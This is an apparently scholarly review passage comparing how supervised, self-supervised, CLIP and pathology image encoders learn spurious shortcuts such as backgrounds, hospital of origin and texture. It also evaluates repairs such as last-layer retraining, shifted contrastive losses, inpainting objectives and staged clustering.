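De Santis and colleagues examined what goes into PatchCore's distances by training a sparse autoencoder to split the difference between each image patch and its nearest normal patch into 64 features per product category. A multimodal language model then labelled each feature. On average, it labelled about 41 as distractors, such as glare, and only 22 as signs of an anomaly. Removing a distractor lowered the scores of good and defective images by similar amounts on average, so distractors acted much like the noise in the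 invented example. But removing all of them raised the AUROC on the changed RobustAD images from 60.7% to 65.0%, while removing the same number of random features left it at about 60%. The distractors therefore interfered with the ranking as well as raising the scores. On the circuit boards, removing them raised the AUROC only to 49.0%, about the same as chance. The labels are also a language model's guesses, and the method needs some defective examples, which factories often lack.

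## Comparisons across many models, benchmarks and hospitals

The tests with truck logos and resized product images each examined one change that Kauffmann and colleagues had chosen. Broader comparisons give conflicting results on whether unsupervised encoders are more prone to shortcuts than supervised ones, partly because some test what a representation contains and others test which parts of it a downstream classifier uses.

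### Encoding a feature and relying on it

A representation encodes a feature if some readout of the representation can predict the feature. A classifier relies on a feature if changing only that feature in the input changes the classifier's output.

If the hospital can be read out from a representation, a shortcut is available, but a given diagnostic classifier may not use it. Suppose that processing a piece of tissue at hospital B instead of hospital A shifts its representation by $\delta$. The output of a linear readout with weights $w$ then changes by $w\cdot\delta$. If $\delta=(4,0)$, a readout with weights $(0,1)$ gives the same output for both hospitals, while one with weights $(0.5,1)$ changes its output by 2. The encoder is the same in both cases, and a separate readout could identify the hospital almost perfectly.

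A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights. It gives a new image the most common label among the closest stored images, so the features that dominate the distances also influence its predictions.

### When the shortcut never fails in training

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, compared three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam), four kinds of autoencoder and a supervised network. BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. For each dataset, all the methods trained on the same images with the same augmentations, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective fairly well.

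Two of the datasets were artificial. In the MNIST-CIFAR collages of digits and photographs, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane during training. In CdSprites, colour determines shape. Neither rule holds in the test images. The other two were Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue with or without tumour from several hospitals, and FMoW, which contains satellite images of buildings and other infrastructure. The team also made versions of these two in which the hospital or region was fully correlated with the label during training.

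They fitted one readout on the original training data and another on a small amount of the shifted data. The table gives the accuracy of both on shifted test images. (The first figure in each cell follows from the published accuracy of the refitted readout and the gain from refitting.)

| Task | Self-supervised | Autoencoders | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR, photograph | 51.3% → 86.1% | 50.6% → 79.9% | 50.7% → 51.5% |
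| CdSprites, shape | 33.4% → 82.7% | 33.4% → 52.5% | 33.3% → 44.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 81.0% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 86.9% | 79.4% → 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, fully correlated | 76.8% → 80.9% | 65.1% → 83.1% | 67.5% → 73.4% |
| FMoW, worst group | 22.3% → 29.6% | 15.5% → 22.8% | 28.7% → 35.6% |
| FMoW, fully correlated, worst group | 19.7% → 26.9% | 14.9% → 18.3% | 20.4% → 25.7% |

The refitted readouts on the artificial datasets support Shi and colleagues' conclusion that unsupervised representations are more robust under extreme shifts. The supervised network had learned almost nothing about the photograph, while the unsupervised encoders kept much more information about it.

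With the original readouts, however, all three kinds of encoder did no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy for the two classes of photograph and 33% for the three shapes. A developer with only the skewed labels would have gained nothing from the richer representation. The unsupervised encoders had kept the core feature, but their classifiers failed because the readouts relied on the shortcut.

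The results on real images are less consistent. On ordinary FMoW, the supervised network was the most accurate with either readout. Even after refitting, its accuracy fell from 73.3% on the original data to 35.6% on the shifted data, while the self-supervised average fell from 38.7% to 29.6%. Shi and colleagues emphasise the supervised network's larger drop (37.7 points against 9.1), but it was still ahead after the shift. On the fully correlated version of Camelyon17, self-supervised encoders led by 7.5 points after refitting. That lead depends on the method, since SimCLR scored 85.8% and BYOL 74.8%. The supervised result also varied by about six points between runs.

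Shi and colleagues note that Robinson and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about contrastive learning, and attribute this to readouts that had themselves learned the shortcut. This can't explain the results on Trifeature, where shape, texture and colour varied independently, so colour could not help a readout predict shape. Robinson and colleagues also showed only that a contrastive encoder can neglect one feature in favour of another, which is compatible with a supervised network neglecting it even more.

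### Similar mistakes with and without labels

If the training objective were the main source of shortcuts, networks trained with and without labels should make different mistakes on new images. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. They compared eight self-supervised and 24 supervised convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with human results from more than 130,000 trials. The self-supervised networks were trained with six contrastive methods, including MoCo and SimCLR (in three sizes), and had linear readouts trained on ImageNet labels.

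Geirhos and colleagues tested the networks on 12 kinds of image distortion, such as noise and reduced contrast. The self-supervised networks performed within the range of the supervised ones, except for SimCLR, which did much better on uniform noise, low contrast and images with only fine detail. SimCLR's augmentations did not include these exact distortions. The researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from its objective or its augmentations.

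The team also measured whether networks got the same images wrong. Two networks that are each right 80% of the time will agree, by being both right or both wrong, on 68% of images even if their errors are independent. Error consistency, $\kappa$, measures the agreement beyond this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two networks agreed on 84% of images, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. On silhouettes, line drawings and images with conflicting shape and texture, a supervised and a self-supervised network agreed about as closely as two networks of the same kind. The networks agreed much less with humans than with each other.

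Both kinds of network also relied more on texture than on shape. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, most of the networks classified it by texture. Of the images that SimCLR classified by either shape or texture, it classified 58.3% to 61.2% by texture. That was a lower share than for most of the other networks, but similar to the 60.7% for Inception-V3, a supervised network. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentations affected this texture bias more than either the objective or the architecture did.

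These results are evidence against a large difference between contrastive and supervised learning on the same photographs. They don't extend to autoencoders or CLIP, and some of the similarity could arise because the readouts were all trained on the same labels.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) found a similar pattern in 89 models. It ranked the images in each class by how strongly they showed features that usually accompany the class, and measured how much accuracy fell from the top of the ranking to the bottom. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 across pairs of models, so a class with a large gap in one model usually had a large gap in others. That suggests the gap depends heavily on the photographs of a class, whichever learner is used. But some objects may be hard to recognise outside their usual surroundings.

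In the same study, CLIP was more accurate on the bottom images than is usual for models with similar accuracy on the top ones, but much of this advantage disappeared when a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet labels replaced the original one. The encoder was frozen, so the new classifier must have caused the drop.

### When the training data contain exceptions

In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained SimCLR, SimSiam and supervised networks from scratch on five datasets with known shortcuts. The shortcut was a strong but imperfect guide to the class, so the training data included some exceptions. They then fitted readouts on labelled data from which they had removed the correlation. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

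| Dataset | Core feature | Shortcut | SimCLR | SimSiam | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 76.7% (82.1%) | 77.5% (81.9%) | 81.7% (91.9%) |
| Coloured MNIST | Digit | Colour | 81.7% (82.5%) | 80.7% (82.1%) | 94.9% (98.4%) |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 45.5% (55.1%) | 42.3% (55.8%) | 83.5% (89.8%) |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | Object | Colour of the lines | 36.5% (69.3%) | 43.4% (75.1%) | 79.6% (89.9%) |
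| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water | 43.8% (47.5%) | 48.3% (50.7%) | 41.1% (67.9%) |

The supervised encoder had the higher worst-group accuracy on four of the five. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, but the difference probably comes from whether the shortcut ever fails in the training data. If it never fails, a supervised network can fit every label without learning the core feature, but if there are exceptions, the network must learn something else to fit them. An unsupervised learner doesn't use the labels, so an exception doesn't count as an error.

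SimSiam's average accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift was close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, so its low worst-group accuracy there isn't clear evidence of a shortcut. These encoders had learned little that was useful for the task, perhaps because the datasets are small. On CelebA, Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was smaller for SimSiam than for the supervised network.

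The best evidence against the unsupervised encoders comes from CIFAR-10 with lines. SimSiam averaged 75.1% on it but scored 31.7 points lower on its worst group. The gap for the supervised network was 10.3 points.

Hamidieh and colleagues also evaluated CLIP and encoders pretrained on ImageNet. With ImageNet pretraining, SimSiam's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 48.3% to 79.3%, close to the 84.3% of a supervised ImageNet encoder. SimSiam and SimCLR scored higher than the supervised encoder on CelebA (84.4% and 87.2% against 79.4%) but lower on MetaShift (69.5% and 79.7% against 83.1%). Different training images, and in most cases a larger network, removed most of the self-supervised encoders' disadvantage without changing the objective.

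### Do the augmentations favour the shortcut?

Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the problem to augmentations that disturb the core feature more than the shortcut. Their model has two classes and two values of the shortcut, which make four groups of equal size. In an invented example, suppose that the two views of an image have these chances of appearing to come from:

- the same group: 60%
- groups with the same shortcut but different classes: 25%
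- groups with the same class but different shortcuts: 10%
- groups that differ in both: 5%

The shortcut then differs between views 15% of the time and the class 30% of the time. If both features take the values $+1$ and $-1$, their correlations across views are $1-2\times0.15=0.7$ and $1-2\times0.3=0.4$. These are the same $r$ values that determined the outcome of the two-feature example with the spectral contrastive loss. The strength of each feature in the representation is proportional to $\sqrt r$, which is 0.84 for the shortcut and 0.63 for the class. The shortcut is stronger even though the four groups are the same size and the two features are uncorrelated.

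They infer that a readout on this representation will rely on the shortcut. But the class is still present and separates the examples perfectly, so a readout would favour the shortcut only if the shortcut also predicted the class in the labelled data, or if noise obscured the class.

To test the premise, the team trained classifiers on CLIP's representations to distinguish pairs of groups and measured their errors on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups with the same background but different types of bird, and 11.2% for groups with the same type of bird but different backgrounds. On CelebA, the corresponding errors were 10.4% and 3.7%. These results fit the explanation, but CLIP may be worse at telling these birds apart than land from water even without augmentations.

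Balancing the groups during unsupervised training did not reliably help. Showing the smaller groups more often raised SimSiam's worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA but lowered it by 19.4 points on CIFAR-10 with lines. This is some evidence that the correlation in the data is not the whole cause, but it is weak because repeating a few images adds no new examples.

The team also tested a SimSiam readout on images with the object hidden. They fitted the readout on a balanced subset of Hard ImageNet, which contains 15 classes for which models rely heavily on surroundings. Accuracy was 79.5% on intact images and 53.5% after the team covered the object and the box around it, compared with 6.7% for guessing. The readout had therefore learned to use the surroundings, although this test doesn't measure how much it relies on them when the object is visible.

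### CLIP and animals in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs of 45 kinds of animal. For each animal, they selected one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and another on which it did badly, giving 7,174 photographs with easy backgrounds and 5,926 with hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

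Across 21 CLIP models, accuracy fell by 9.4 to 30.2 points from the easy photographs to the hard ones. Across 15 supervised ImageNet models, it fell by 7.7 to 20.3 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised models are more robust to these shortcuts. Models that are less accurate overall tend to have larger drops, however, so it is useful to compare models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs:

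| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| Supervised VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, trained on DataComp | 80.4% | 64.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained by OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| Supervised ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

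In these pairs the supervised models lead on the hard photographs by 0.2 to 4.7 points. The way the benchmark was built could explain a lead of this size, because if two models are equally prone to shortcuts but use different ones, choosing photographs that the first gets wrong will make it look worse. Wang and colleagues wanted a benchmark biased in this direction because earlier ones had targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models and made CLIP look robust. Neither kind of benchmark fairly tests which models are more robust overall. The supervised models had also trained with labels for these animals, whereas CLIP classified them by matching each photograph to class names.

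Researchers also disagree about how much of the drop comes from the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that, for two strong CLIP models, masking out the background left the gaps almost unchanged at around 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint and scale, and to confusion between similar species. Photographs of an animal on grass and on snow can also differ in all these ways.

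Waterbirds is a more controlled test because it puts the same cut-out birds on different backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. So CLIP does rely on backgrounds, even if they explain only part of the drop on CounterAnimal.

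Wang and colleagues also prove that a linear version of CLIP can learn such a shortcut. In their model, $y$ is the class and $a$ is the background that usually accompanies it, each $+1$ or $-1$. An image contains an object feature with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a background feature with mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $s$, where $s<\sigma$ and $\mu\ge(\sigma^2+2)/2$. If the background almost always matches the class in training and the dataset is large, the error on images where it doesn't match is at least about

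$$1-F\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2+2-2\mu}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2)^2\sigma^2+(2\mu-1)^2s^2}}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=1$, $\mu=2$ and $s=0.5$, the fraction is $-1/2.5=-0.4$, so the error is at least 66%. By a similar formula, accuracy is at least 98% when the background does match. The background dominates because it is both stronger and less noisy than the object.

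The theorem has no counterpart for supervised training, so it doesn't show that CLIP's objective is worse. The team also fine-tuned CLIP models on pictures whose background colour matched the class 80% of the time. Training with the CLIP objective was no more robust than supervised training, even when the captions mentioned the colour. This suggests that the two objectives are similarly vulnerable to the shortcut, which is a weaker conclusion than the CounterAnimal comparison might imply.

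CLIP's drop on CounterAnimal depended on its training data. With the ViT-L/14 architecture, the drop was 17.6 points after training on LAION-400M, 16.0 points after training on LAION-2B, which is about five times larger, and 9.4 points after training on DataComp, which is more carefully filtered. But the error rate roughly doubled from easy to hard photographs in each case, from 17.8% to 33.7% with LAION-2B and from 10.7% to 20.1% with DataComp. Filtering may therefore have improved recognition in general without making CLIP less dependent on the background. Among models trained on LAION-2B, larger ones also had smaller drops, from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 points for ViT-bigG/14.

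A model's robustness also depends on the type of shortcut. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious visual correlations than linear classifiers, but much worse when images contained misleading text. That agrees with the truck experiment, in which a logo misled CLIP's readout far more than it misled the others.

### Reading the hospital from a tissue sample

Pathology laboratories differ in how they cut, stain and scan tissue, and these differences can reveal where an image came from. PubMedCLIP's map, which grouped X-rays by dataset, suggested a similar problem in radiology.

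Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, studied nine encoders trained on tissue images without labels. They trained linear classifiers to predict each image's source from the encoders' features, keeping each patient's images together when splitting the data. Accuracy was over 90% for most encoders on lung tumours from five sources, and almost perfect on lymph nodes from two Dutch hospitals. The encoders that did best on medical tasks generally also encoded the source most strongly.

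The team then tested whether a classifier would rely on this information. They fitted linear readouts to tell tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 lymph-node images, and varied how closely tumours were associated with one hospital:

| Tumour share of training images, hospital A | Tumour share, hospital B | Does the hospital predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | No |
| 67% | 33% | Weakly |
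| 83% | 17% | Strongly |
| 100% | 0% | Perfectly |

The test images reversed the association, so all the tumours came from hospital B and all the normal tissue from hospital A. With balanced training data, accuracy was above 90%. It was considerably lower in the third row, and in the fourth it was below the 50% expected from guessing.

The fourth row is a severe test because tumour and hospital are indistinguishable in its training labels, so no fitting method could determine which one the developer meant. The third row is more informative because its training data included 5,000 exceptions, and the readouts still lost accuracy. The test contained only images for which the hospital was misleading, so the results measure accuracy on the worst groups rather than in a typical clinic.

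Newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow encoded the hospital more strongly than older ones but lost less accuracy in the second and third rows, so readouts using them relied less on the hospital. This may be because the newer encoders also represent tumours more clearly, which would make the correct feature easier for a readout to use. Correcting the stain colours only partly reduced the problem.

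De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology encoders on 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Linear readouts identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. For each patch, the team also examined the 50 patches with the most similar representations and calculated

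$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

Virchow2 was the only encoder to score above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A score of 1 is the right dividing line because the patches were selected so that a randomly chosen one had about a 21% chance of sharing the cancer type and the same chance of sharing the centre. But an encoder that arranged the patches at random would also score about 1, so the index has to be read together with accuracy.

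The effect also appeared in the errors of nearest-neighbour classifiers. For breast and colon cancer, the team looked at the neighbours that had voted for the wrong label. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-label neighbours did. A linear readout was also more likely to misclassify the patches that these classifiers often got wrong because of the centre. The study did not, however, deliberately correlate centre with diagnosis to measure the resulting loss.

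Encoders that were better at identifying the centre also tended to be better at identifying the cancer. De Jong and colleagues suspect that some of the cancer accuracy depends on information about the centre. But most cancer types in their data came from several centres, which limits how much knowing the centre could help. The correlation may instead mean that some encoders retain more information of every kind.

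*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) analysed a chest X-ray foundation model and a baseline model using 127,118 images from 42,884 patients. It tested whether the distribution of features differed by sex or race, then compared disease detection across these groups. The second step is needed because a test on so many images can detect very small differences in features. Even a real difference might reflect how common a disease is in each group rather than a classifier's use of sex or race.

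None of these pathology comparisons can show whether the learner or the data matters more. The encoders in the study by Kömen and colleagues differed in objective, architecture and data all at once. The smallest was a SimCLR network trained on 400,000 image patches, while Virchow was a much larger network trained with DINOv2, another self-supervised method, on 1.5 million whole slides. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later evaluation led by Kömen that covered 20 encoders, with robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Encoders with more training data were generally more robust (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust, and correcting both the images and the representations still left some loss of accuracy between hospitals.

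## Repairing the classifier or repairing the representation

A developer can test whether the representation contains the core feature by refitting a readout on labelled data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. Refitting can also repair the classifier, but if it fails even with plenty of data, the developer has to change the encoder.

In the earlier readout example with a core amplitude of 0.1, a shortcut amplitude of 1 and a weight penalty of 0.1, the classifier relied mostly on the shortcut. If the developer refits the readout on data in which the shortcut matches the label half the time, the shortcut's weight drops to zero and the core feature contributes $0.1^2/(0.1^2+0.1)\approx0.09$. This contribution is small, but no other term offsets it, so the classifier gets every image right.

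If the encoder had suppressed the core feature, its amplitude would be zero and the new readout would do no better than chance. Many real cases fall in between, because representations contain noise. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 obscures the core component, a readout that relies on that component gets about 16% of images wrong, and rebalancing the labelled data can't change that error rate.

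When refitting the classifier fixes a failure, the encoder may still have contributed to it, and changing the encoder might have fixed it too. In the example, an encoder with a core amplitude of 1 would have prevented the failure without any rebalancing.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the refitting approach on networks trained with labels. Their procedure has four steps:

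1. Train a network on all the training data in the usual way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest as an encoder.
3. From held-out examples, take the whole of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from every other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the encoder's outputs for these examples. Repeat this with ten random samples and average the weights.

The balanced set is small compared with the number of outputs, so the method penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Only the strength of this penalty needs tuning.

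They compared the results with Group DRO, which trains the whole network while giving extra weight to the groups with the highest loss. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, whereas last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out set. Two of the four datasets contain text. In MultiNLI, negation words such as "never" often accompany contradictions, and in CivilComments, mentions of gender, race or religion often accompany toxic comments.

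| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining one layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell on all four, because that average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually helps. On Waterbirds, only 5% of the training images show a bird on the wrong background. A developer who expects the same mix of images in use would lose about four points of average accuracy by making this repair.

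### Weak features and missing ones

Kirichenko and colleagues tested what the Waterbirds networks had learned by replacing the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. One network had trained on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the original test images but 94% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could therefore recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

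All these networks started from ImageNet weights, so they may have already learned about birds. The team therefore also trained networks from scratch on collages. The top half of each collage showed a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that are harder to tell apart: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The bottom half always determined the label. When the top half also matched the label in every training image, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%.

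A readout fitted to balanced data then recovered the harder digits and the clothing well, but not the cars and trucks. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that a supervised network learned almost nothing about the photographs in similar collages. When the top half matched the label in 99% of the training images instead of all of them, the new readout recovered even the cars and trucks almost as well as a network trained without the shortcut.

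So a few exceptions in the training data were enough to make a supervised network learn the core feature. This is consistent with Hamidieh and colleagues' comparison, where the training data also contained exceptions and the supervised encoders performed best.

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the weights in the last layer, not the features. Kauffmann and colleagues say nearly the opposite about unsupervised models, but the two teams studied different kinds of learner. Retraining the readout can't help with the digits in Colorful-Moving-MNIST. The digits are independent of the backgrounds, so Li and colleagues were already fitting their readouts on data with no misleading correlation to remove, and the SimCLR readout still failed.

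The encoders pretrained on photographs look more like the weak-feature case. Readouts on SimCLR and Barlow Twins identified most fish even in photographs without people, so training the readouts on a balanced set of labelled fish might reduce their reliance on people. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test this.

Last-layer retraining also has limits when the feature is present. An ImageNet network classified 21.4% of images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on Stylized ImageNet, which removes the original textures from ImageNet, the share rose to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on Stylized ImageNet reached 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer, and to 60.3% with full retraining.

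### How much the encoder contributes

If the last layer were the only problem, the choice of encoder would not matter. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders by retraining the last layer of each on balanced data and measuring worst-group accuracy.

Special training methods made little difference once the last layer was refit. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% before the refit and 91.1% after it, while Group DRO gave 90.6% before and 90% after, so Group DRO had mostly improved the last layer. Across all the datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the refit.

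The choice of encoder mattered more. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels and never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with a new readout, and 92.9% when the team first trained it on Waterbirds. A larger network, ConvNeXt, pretrained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes, reached 94% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Those classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds, so its success is weak evidence about encoders that have never seen relevant labels. On satellite images, where pretraining on photographs is less relevant, training on the target data helped every model, but the highest worst-region accuracy was still only 50.6%.

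Izmailov and colleagues also compared ResNet-50s that started from different weights and were then trained on each target dataset. Supervised pretraining gave the best results, but SimCLR, Barlow Twins and DINO were highly competitive. Starting from random weights was much worse on birds and satellite images. Because all the networks were trained on target labels, the comparison shows that self-supervised pretraining is a good starting point, but not how the encoders would perform if frozen.

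Some of their results show whether a training choice affected the last layer or the representation. On CelebA, training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after it. Weight decay had therefore improved the last layer but not the representation. Augmentations could damage the representation. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, reduced worst-region accuracy on the satellite images from 42% to 30% even after the refit.

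In one chest X-ray dataset, most patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, so a classifier can use the drain as a shortcut. Fitting a new readout seldom helped. Refitting is useful only when the old weights are the problem, and the original classifiers seemed to weight their features well.

### Shifting the embeddings during training

For suppressed features, the repair has to reach the encoder. Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification, which makes the feature that the encoder currently uses less helpful for matching. Let $v$ be the embedding of one view, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_i^-$ those of the negatives, all of length one. Each training step works as follows:

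1. Move the partner a distance $\varepsilon$ away from $v$, to $v^+-\varepsilon v$.
2. Move every negative the same distance towards $v$, to $v_i^-+\varepsilon v$.
3. Compute the contrastive loss with the shifted embeddings.
4. Update the encoder to reduce the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

These shifts raise the loss more than any others of length $\varepsilon$. If the encoder matches cars by colour, they make the partner's colour look less similar and the negatives' colours more similar, so other features become more useful. The ordinary loss stays in the average so that the encoder doesn't unlearn colour.

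To see what the shifts do, the team looked up the training images closest to some shifted embeddings. For one photograph of a car, the closest image after a shift of 0.1 showed a different car with a similar pose and colour. A shift of 0.2 changed the pose and colour, and a shift of 1 also changed the type of vehicle.

Since $v$ has length one, the shift just lowers the partner's similarity by $\varepsilon$ and raises each negative's similarity by $\varepsilon$. The shifted loss is therefore

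$$\ell_\varepsilon=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^--v\cdot v^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

The ordinary loss is the same expression without the factor $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, which multiplies the weight of every negative. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about 1.5 at $\tau=0.5$ and about 55 at $\tau=0.05$. The change takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

As the number of negatives grows, the 1 inside the formula's logarithm becomes negligible, and the factor only adds the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$ to the loss, which doesn't change which encoders minimise it. The suppressing encoders of Proposition 1 therefore minimise the shifted loss too, so any benefit has to come from the course of training with a limited number of negatives.

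Such a benefit is plausible because once an encoder can easily tell a pair from its negatives, the sum in the formula is small and the ordinary loss hardly changes the encoder. If the sum is 0.1, the strength of the update is proportional to $0.1/1.1\approx0.09$. A factor of 1.5 raises this to $0.15/1.15\approx0.13$, so training continues to improve the separation. Unlike a lower temperature, the factor doesn't change the relative weight of the negatives within a batch, which may be why the method avoids some of the trade-offs between features.

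On Trifeature, Robinson and colleagues report better readouts for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures they tried. The gains on more realistic data were smaller. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, a linear readout explained 61.5% of the variation in a measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but not every outcome showed a statistically significant improvement.

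Training on the shifted loss alone gave an average accuracy of 76.0%, about the same as the 75.9% from the ordinary loss, so the combination seems to matter. None of these tests changed the relation between a shortcut and the label, so they show that the encoder represents somewhat more but don't show whether classifiers built on it rely less on shortcuts.

### Adding a prediction task

Li and colleagues change the objective more drastically. Their encoder has to match views and also supply enough information for a second network, the decoder, to fill in hidden patches of the image. The total loss is

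$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda\mathcal{L}_p$$

where $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the contrastive loss, $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the error in the reconstructed pixels and $\lambda=10$. If the encoder ignores the digit in a picture, the decoder gets the digit's pixels wrong and $\mathcal{L}_p$ stays high. Users need only the encoder, so the repair costs them nothing extra.

This repair recovered the digits in Colorful-Moving-MNIST without using digit labels, so the contrastive loss had given the model no incentive to learn the digits.

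The method also made the encoder less dependent on well-chosen augmentations. With the full set of augmentations on ImageNet, it was no better than MoCo (71.0% against 71.1%). With random crops alone, it reached 64.1%, compared with 59.0% for MoCo. Removing the other augmentations still lowered its accuracy by 6.9 points, so the prediction task didn't fully replace them.

The benefit was largest for frozen encoders. On MPII, a dataset of people in everyday activities, Li and colleagues measured how often a model located parts of the body correctly:

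| Training | Frozen encoder | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 60.8% | 87.1% |
| MoCo | 61.4% | 87.2% |
| BYOL | 61.4% | 87.2% |
| Contrastive learning plus inpainting | 65.1% | 87.8% |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised every score by more than 20 points and reduced the advantage over MoCo from 3.7 points to 0.6. If a developer has enough pose labels to fine-tune, changing the unsupervised objective improves the score only slightly.

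An added prediction task supplies missing features but doesn't remove shortcuts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the information it preserves may be irrelevant to later tasks. A readout trained on data in which an irrelevant feature predicts the label can still rely on that feature. Reconstruction also favours whatever takes up many pixels, so it might improve the representation of a hairline crack less than that of a digit.

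### Training in stages

The method of Zhang and colleagues exploits a result that looked like a drawback. By Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, an encoder learns nothing about a feature that the positive pair shares with all its negatives. This makes it possible to steer an encoder away from a feature that an earlier encoder has already learned:

1. Train an encoder with the usual contrastive loss.
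2. Sort the training images into clusters of similar representations.
3. Train another encoder, taking the negatives for each image only from its own cluster.
4. Cluster the images again by the new representation, and take the next encoder's negatives only from images that share both cluster assignments.
5. Join the representations from all the encoders into one long vector.

If the original encoder sorted objects by colour, the next one has to distinguish red objects from one another, so it must use shape or texture. It may lose colour information, but the long vector still contains the original encoder's output.

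The number of rounds is limited because each cluster must contain enough images to fill a batch. With $M$ images, batches of size $b$ and $K$ clusters per round, the number of rounds $N$ must satisfy $K^N\le M/b$. For 100,000 images, batches of 256 and ten clusters per round, $M/b$ is about 391, so at most two rounds are possible. The method also assumes that clusters follow the dominant feature. If they mix several features, the next encoder can keep using the same shortcut within a cluster.

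The method raised CLIP's average accuracy on MMVP from 20.0% to 32.6%. If each of the nine categories has 15 items, as the scores suggest, this is an increase from 27 to 44 correct items out of 135. A CLIP-style objective with different negatives can therefore learn differences between the pictures that the original encoder missed. But two thirds of the items remained wrong, and part of the gain may come from using several encoders, which together have more capacity than one.

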